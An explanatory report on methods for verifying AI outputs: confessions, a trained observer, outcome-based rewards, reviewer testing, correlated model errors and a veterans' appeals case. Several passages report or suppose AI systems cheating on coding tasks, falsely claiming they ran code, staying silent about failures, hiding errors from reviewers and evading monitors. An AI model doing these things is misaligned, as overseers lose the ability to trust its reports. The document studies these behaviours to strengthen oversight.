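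Confessions work less well for unintentional mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all the violations that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or errors the model hadn't detected. The compliance agent had wrongly classified page 412 as a draft, so it would not have confessed to using the wrong limit. It might have listed the missing signature as a judgement call, which would have given the reviewer a place to start.

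Further training may also undo a model's habit of admitting failure. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that these admissions are unstable under reinforcement learning. Anchoring, a technique meant to preserve them, had no detectable effect on average in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion, it reduced both silence about failures and false claims of success, and came closer to eliminating the silence. Developers should therefore retest confessions whenever they retrain a model, especially on tasks that reward reporting success.

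### Training an observer inside the model

A confession covers a fixed list of questions, but a reviewer may have others. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds an *observer* to a model. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant that serves users, but has a separate role and answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy.

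The researchers trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B. It first learned to predict features of the assistant's answers and to identify hidden instructions from the way the assistant wrote. It then learned to predict how editing the prompt would change an answer, with the Brier score as its reward. A question about the compliance agent might be, "Would it still have reported the third breach without the consultant's email?"

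The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on five kinds of misbehaviour that it had not trained on. Asking the original assistant directly scored 0.776, and a stronger outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828. Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer got useful information from sharing the assistant's weights.

Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor by other means. The AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892 for direct questions and from 0.828 to 0.848 for the outside model. The assistant may have begun to behave in more obvious ways, the observer's skill may have spread to the assistant's answers, or the model's internal activity may have become easier to interpret. The small gain for the outside model is evidence against the first explanation, but the experiments could not determine which of the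 three was correct.

The averages hide some losses, because most methods became worse at detecting cheating on programming tasks and produced false claims of having run code. The study also covered only one model, without reasoning traces, and its test for cheating had only 40 examples, some of them honest. Even if the result holds elsewhere, a later reviewer who has only the transcript can expect a much smaller benefit than one who can still question the old model. The organisation should therefore record the observer's answers to standard questions when the agent delivers its report, and keep the model for questions that arise later.

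The researchers recommend against using the observer's reports to reward the assistant, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer. OpenAI separates rewards for a similar reason.

### Using later outcomes as labels

Some answers need no grader at the time, because events eventually show whether they were right. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events such as elections and company decisions. For each question, the model saw only news published before a cutoff date and gave a probability *p* that the event would happen. A separate model, with access to later news, decided whether it had. The reward was

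*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*),

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. If the event happened, a forecast of 70% scores about −0.36 and a forecast of 1% about −4.6.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell by about half. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. The model that judged the outcomes sometimes made mistakes, but it never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster could not learn to influence it.

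The events took only days or weeks to settle, and all of them had happened before training began. Most findings in a compliance report are never settled this clearly. No later event will show whether a storage limit was 15,000 litres, so somebody has to review the finding.

### Rewarding outputs that survive review

A developer could use those reviews as training labels, lowering a producer's reward when a reviewer reverses its output. The simplest version, which rewards any output that nobody overturns, brings back the problem of training for approval. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They then reverse

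0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of outputs.

If the producer halves its errors, the share of its outputs that reviewers overturn falls to 8.75%. If it makes the same number of errors but hides them so well that reviewers catch only 40%, the share falls to 8.5%. Training that rewards a lower share would therefore slightly favour the producer that hides its errors.

Knowing how accurate the reviewers used to be does not solve this. If *R* is the share of outputs reversed, *r* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and *f* the share of right outputs they overturn, the error rate is

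(*R* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If the developer kept using the original 80% and 5%, the producer that hides its errors would appear to be wrong 4.7% of the time instead of 10%. The developer therefore has to measure *r* again after each round of training, using outputs with known errors.

Complaints also distort the training signal, because a company has a reason to contest the false storage breach but no reason to contest the report's failure to mention the late spill notice. A producer trained only on contested findings could therefore learn to report fewer breaches. Random audits would supply examples of the omissions that companies don't contest. An output that nobody has examined should count as unlabelled, and one that a reviewer tried and failed to check within its budget should not earn the reward for a correct answer.

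A reversal may come after the model that produced the output has been replaced. If reviews take a year and a developer releases a model every three months, it will have released four more models before the first reversals arrive. Penalising the old model is then pointless, but the developer can still train its current model on a fact the reversal established, such as the limit on 3 March. It can give that model the original 600 pages, withhold everything learned since, and reward the model for getting the limit right. This works only if the developer has the complete original file and the model has not learned the result from a published account of the review.

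*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect graders, finds that random reviewer errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make its performance collapse. Errors tied to particular kinds of input can gradually reduce accuracy even if the model cannot trigger them. For example, a reviewer that wrongly denies that new software exists might teach the model to avoid mentioning it.

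The synthesis also describes a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Rewards from this grader would discourage correct answers to hard problems, where they are most valuable. The share of wrong answers it rejected also fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded became stronger. A reviewer that is reliable today may therefore become a poor source of rewards for later producers, even if its own abilities stay the same.

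A safer design would use two reviewers. The first would establish the facts from the original file and any later evidence, without seeing the producer's report. The second would review the report with an ordinary budget. The producer would get the highest reward when its answer was right and the second reviewer confirmed it. If its answer was wrong, it would get a smaller penalty when the second reviewer found the error than when the reviewer missed it. An agent trained this way would do better to cite page 412 than to hide it, even if it still believed the permit was a draft.

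## Testing whether wrong outputs are overturned

A format can make outputs easier to review without helping reviewers overturn more of the wrong ones. In the study of the web-browsing agent, for example, the improved specification display saved a little time, but people caught no more errors with it. To test a format, an organisation has to give reviewers outputs it already knows to be right or wrong and record which ones they overturn.

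### Setting up the test

In the compliance case, the organisation could test the six-part justification against ordinary reports as follows.

1. Collect findings with known answers, such as storage findings from closed cases in which someone has since checked the permit register.
2. Include wrong findings with the kinds of error that the agent actually makes.
3. Have the agent write up every finding in both formats, without changing its conclusion.
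4. Give all reviewers the same budget, instructions, tools and files, and never show a reviewer the same finding twice.
5. Repeat the test with reviewers of several strengths, including some that are more capable than the agent.
6. Compare their decisions with the known answers.

The third step matters because asking for contrary evidence in the format may lead the agent to notice its own mistake. That would be a benefit, but the organisation should measure it separately. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the format improved the review or left fewer errors to find.

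In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) show why the fourth and fifth steps are necessary. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then compared 12 AI reviewing systems. With a one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% of numerical errors in a single response and 91.1% when it could run code. If the reviewers of one format had better instructions or tools, the resulting difference in catch rates could be wrongly attributed to the format.

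### Planting realistic errors

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency, each at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, because a paper full of mistakes would have been unrealistic. The systems also reviewed an unaltered copy of each paper, which showed how often they raised false alarms.

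Tests often start with errors that are too easy to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, models found nearly all of the first set, so the author made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer asked about it. A compliance test should therefore include missing findings, for example by removing the late spill from a report that had correctly identified it.

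An altered sentence can also contradict the rest of the document, and a reviewer can find the contradiction without knowing which version is right. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes changing a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in one place while the results still gave the original figure. Natural errors are often consistent throughout a document. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every reviewing system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

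A more realistic method is to plant the error in the agent's input. The tester could give the agent a scan of page 412 that reads "10,000" instead of "15,000", let it write its report, and then give the reviewers the original page. The report would be wrong but internally consistent, as it would be if the scanning program had misread the page. The test should also include some of the agent's own past mistakes, because a reviewer may share the assumptions that produced them.

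### What to measure

A reviewer can notice a problem without acting on it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system mentioned 27% of the errors in its final reviews. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the reviews. A test should therefore record each stage of the review.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the compliance case |
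|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of wrong outputs that the reviewer doubts | It suspects the third finding. |
| Location | Share of wrong outputs in which it names the actual mistake | It says the permit limit had changed, not that the tank gauge was faulty. |
| Correct reversals | Share of wrong outputs that it overturns | It withdraws the third finding. |
| False reversals | Share of right outputs that it overturns | It withdraws the skipped inspection. |
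| Cost per correct reversal | Cost of all reviews divided by the number of correct reversals | It includes the cost of reviews that changed nothing. |

Cost per error caught is misleading on its own. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Gemini 3 Flash cost a tenth of a cent per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5, but it caught only 36 errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 71. Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost $8.77 per error, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system. The study did not measure false alarms, so it cannot show which system would have done the most good.

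Suppose an organisation tests two formats on 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and each review costs $2. Reviewing all 200 in one format costs $400.

| Result | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overturned, out of 40 | 18 | 28 |
| Right outputs overturned, out of 160 | 8 | 24 |
| Cost per correct reversal | $22.22 | $14.29 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 30 | 36 |

The last row assumes that reviewers replace every wrong output they overturn with a right answer, and every right output they overturn with a wrong one. With format A, reviewers miss 22 errors and introduce 8, leaving 30. With format B, they miss 12 and introduce 24, leaving 36. B costs less per correct reversal, but A leaves fewer errors. Accepting every output without review would leave 40 errors, so review removes 10 overall with format A and 4 with format B.

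B leads to ten fewer missed errors but 16 more false reversals, so it could still be the better choice if a missed error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a false reversal.

The result also depends on the share of wrong outputs in the test. At the same rates, in a real batch of 1,000 outputs with 80 errors, reviewers using format A would correct 36 errors and introduce 46, while those using B would correct 56 and introduce 138. Both groups would do more harm than good if all mistakes were equally serious. Testers usually plant errors at a higher rate than they occur in real work, so they should report the rates for wrong and right outputs separately, then recalculate the result using the real error rate.

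A test of this size can detect only large differences. Reviewers overturn 25 percentage points more of the wrong outputs in Format B, but the test includes only 40 wrong outputs, so the margin of error is about 21 points either way. The organisation would need several hundred wrong outputs to detect a difference of 10 points reliably.

### Trying out the correction

A reviewer's claim about where the error occurred is harder to score when an agent took many steps, because a correction at any of several points might have let the agent succeed. *ReplayRCA* therefore judges a correction by whether the agent then succeeds, but the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. When the researchers restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

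The researchers therefore compare each correction with a *placebo*, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and then continues. The score, called *causal repair*, is

success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo,

with five runs for each rate. In one failed task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 reviewing models corrected the email. With seven of these corrections, the agent succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five for the placebo, so each of the seven scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of the five placebo runs, so this correction scored −60.

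Over 62 failures, average scores ranged from +32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. Agreement with other reviewers was a poor substitute for this test. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models most often, choosing the same step on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

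Correcting an error doesn't always reveal what caused it. If a reviewer made the compliance agent check the permit register just before it wrote the third finding, the agent would probably get the limit right. But the reviewer might never learn that the agent had also dismissed page 388 because it lacked a signature. A reviewer who wants to find related errors should still read the record for their common cause.

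*ReplayRCA* also tested live supervision, in which models watched the 62 failing runs and 25 successful ones step by step without knowing which were which. Each could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. On the failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when it reviewed them afterwards but +30.6 when it supervised them live. It often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. Most supervisors interfered with one to three of the successful runs, but GPT-6 Luna interfered with eight.

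The reviewer of an old report can read the whole record, as could the models that reviewed the runs afterwards. But those models knew that every run had failed, while nobody tells the reviewer that the report is wrong. A realistic test should therefore mix right and wrong outputs without telling the reviewer how many there are of each. The scores may not carry over to compliance work, because all the tasks took place in one simulated shop and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

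### Confirmation bias

Reviewers who see an answer first may look for reasons to believe it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own view, then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Afterwards, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

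The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. In the compliance case, a reviewer might search the file for evidence against the 10,000-litre limit, overlook page 412 and become more certain of the limit.

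Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to help. A producer may therefore be poor at helping reviewers find its own mistakes.

Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer, which is an important baseline for any test of reviewers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, they think some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy can raise accuracy even if nobody detects an error in an unfamiliar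 subject, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

The participants were not experts and the model is old, so the exact figures may not apply to today's professional or AI reviewers. A tester can measure the bias by showing some reviewers the producer's answer first and others the evidence first. If the evidence-first group overturns more wrong outputs without overturning more correct ones, the organisation should adopt that order.

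### Errors that producer and reviewer share

A reviewer can examine the evidence with an open mind and still make the same mistake as the producer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A model from another company may therefore provide much less independence than a second person would.

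*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they are accurate, come from the same developer or have the same basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, even after allowing for their accuracy. Using a better model may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge made many of the same grading errors, and still did when the researchers switched to each company's more advanced model.

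Shared errors make agreement less informative. The producer in the earlier example is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the reviewer is right on 95%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 860 of 1,000 answers, five of which are wrong. If 40 of the reviewer's 50 errors instead fall on questions that the producer also got wrong, they agree on 930 answers, 40 of which are wrong. The share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 4.3%, although neither system has become less accurate. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence in this way, though they make an economic argument and do not measure the effect.

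Tests that use only planted errors can hide this weakness. The tester knows a planted error is wrong, whereas the producer treated a natural error as correct, and a similar reviewer may do the same. The test therefore needs natural errors that someone found without using a related model, for example by checking the permit register or interviewing employees.

### Reviewers who are stronger at other things

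A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it reviews a particular kind of work. *ProReviewer*'s best system used a model with 8 billion parameters and caught more planted errors than a rival built on a model with 397 billion. Specialised training does not guarantee good reviewing either. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two smaller models that other researchers had built for reviewing papers, and neither caught more than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they had been trained to review.

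A reviewer may also check some kinds of claim much better than others. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 75.6% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of the citation errors. It did much better on citation errors in machine learning papers, apparently because it was more familiar with that literature. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. For the third finding, giving a reviewer access to the permit register may likewise help more than choosing a larger model. An organisation should report results separately for each kind of claim, since a reviewer that cannot check permits could still have a high average.

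### An experiment on veterans' appeals

The U.S. Board of Veterans' Appeals offers a rare chance to see whether review improves decisions in a working institution, which tests with planted errors can't show. The Board's judges decide appeals from veterans, mostly about disability benefits, and a veteran who loses can appeal to a federal court. For years, the Board randomly selected some of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

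*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection as an experiment. It studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, in which the team had reviewed 5 to 10% of drafts. Because the drafts were chosen at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been equally strong on average. The comparison is therefore more reliable than the one between the Labor Board and its judges, who may have disagreed mainly in difficult cases.

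The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed decisions or sent them back. Yet the Board reported that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate. That figure was the share of sampled drafts in which its own team recorded no error, so it depended on how strict the team was as well as how good the decisions were.

The team was less strict than the court. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the team identified inadequate reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court reversed or returned about three-quarters of them.

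The team also had a conflict of interest, because every error it recorded lowered the accuracy figure that the Board presented to Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress rather than to improve decisions. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had once run the review office, said in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) that some of the Board's most talented attorneys were producing an essentially arbitrary number.

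The results don't mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans appeal only some decisions, presumably including many of the weakest, and the court may return a case for a poor explanation even if the result is right. The experiment shows that this team, with this standard and these incentives, made no measurable difference, not that review can't work.

*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), later testimony by Congress's auditors at GAO, suggests why. It found that the team counted only errors it considered "undebatable". Most of the team and its chief had to agree before they could notify the judge, who could still ignore the advice. The Board did not check whether judges had corrected the errors.

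The Board reported 91.9% accuracy in fiscal year 2022 for appeals under its newer procedure. From 2019 to 2022, the court returned all or part of more than 80% of the Board decisions it reviewed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for these returns concerned inadequate explanations. GAO could not verify the accuracy figures for two of those four years because the Board had lost the original data.

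The Board's definition of an error had long affected its reported accuracy rate. In 2002, GAO had made the opposite complaint, that the measure understated the Board's accuracy by counting faults such as poor formatting. Without those faults, the rate for 2001 would have been 92%. An accuracy rate therefore means little unless its definition of an error matches the harm that the review is supposed to prevent.

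GAO's follow-up reports that by July 2025 the Board had renamed the figure a "quality assurance rate", required a second official to check the calculation, and begun recording whether judges said they would correct errors. It had not completed a plan for studying the causes of common errors, and it rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently.

### What a low reversal rate means

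If reviewers overturn few outputs, the producer may be doing good work or the reviewers may be missing its mistakes. The organisation can find out which by mixing outputs with known answers into the normal reviews.

Suppose reviewers overturn 5% of the compliance agent's ordinary findings and 1% of findings known to be right. The organisation slips in 50 findings known to be wrong. If the reviewers overturn 40 of these, they are catching about 80% of errors, and the formula from the section on training gives an error rate of about 5%. If they overturn only ten, they are catching about 20%, and the agent is probably wrong about 21% of the time, even though the reversal rate for ordinary findings is still 5%.

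Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch ten, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 12% and 40%. An organisation that finds a low catch rate should plant more errors before relying on the estimate, but it already has good reason to distrust its reviewers' approvals.

The veterans' Board could have tested the team with decisions that the court had already returned for inadequate reasoning. It could have removed the identifying details, mixed these decisions with new drafts, and counted how many of the returned decisions the team passed. This would have shown, without waiting for new appeals, whether the team applied a weaker standard than the court did.

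Somebody other than the reviewers should keep the list of planted outputs, and must remove every one before anyone acts on it. Planted outputs should be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually suspicious, and they should look like ordinary work, because some AI models can tell when they are being tested. They should also come from the current version of the producer, because reviewers who catch an old version's mistakes may miss a new version's subtler ones.
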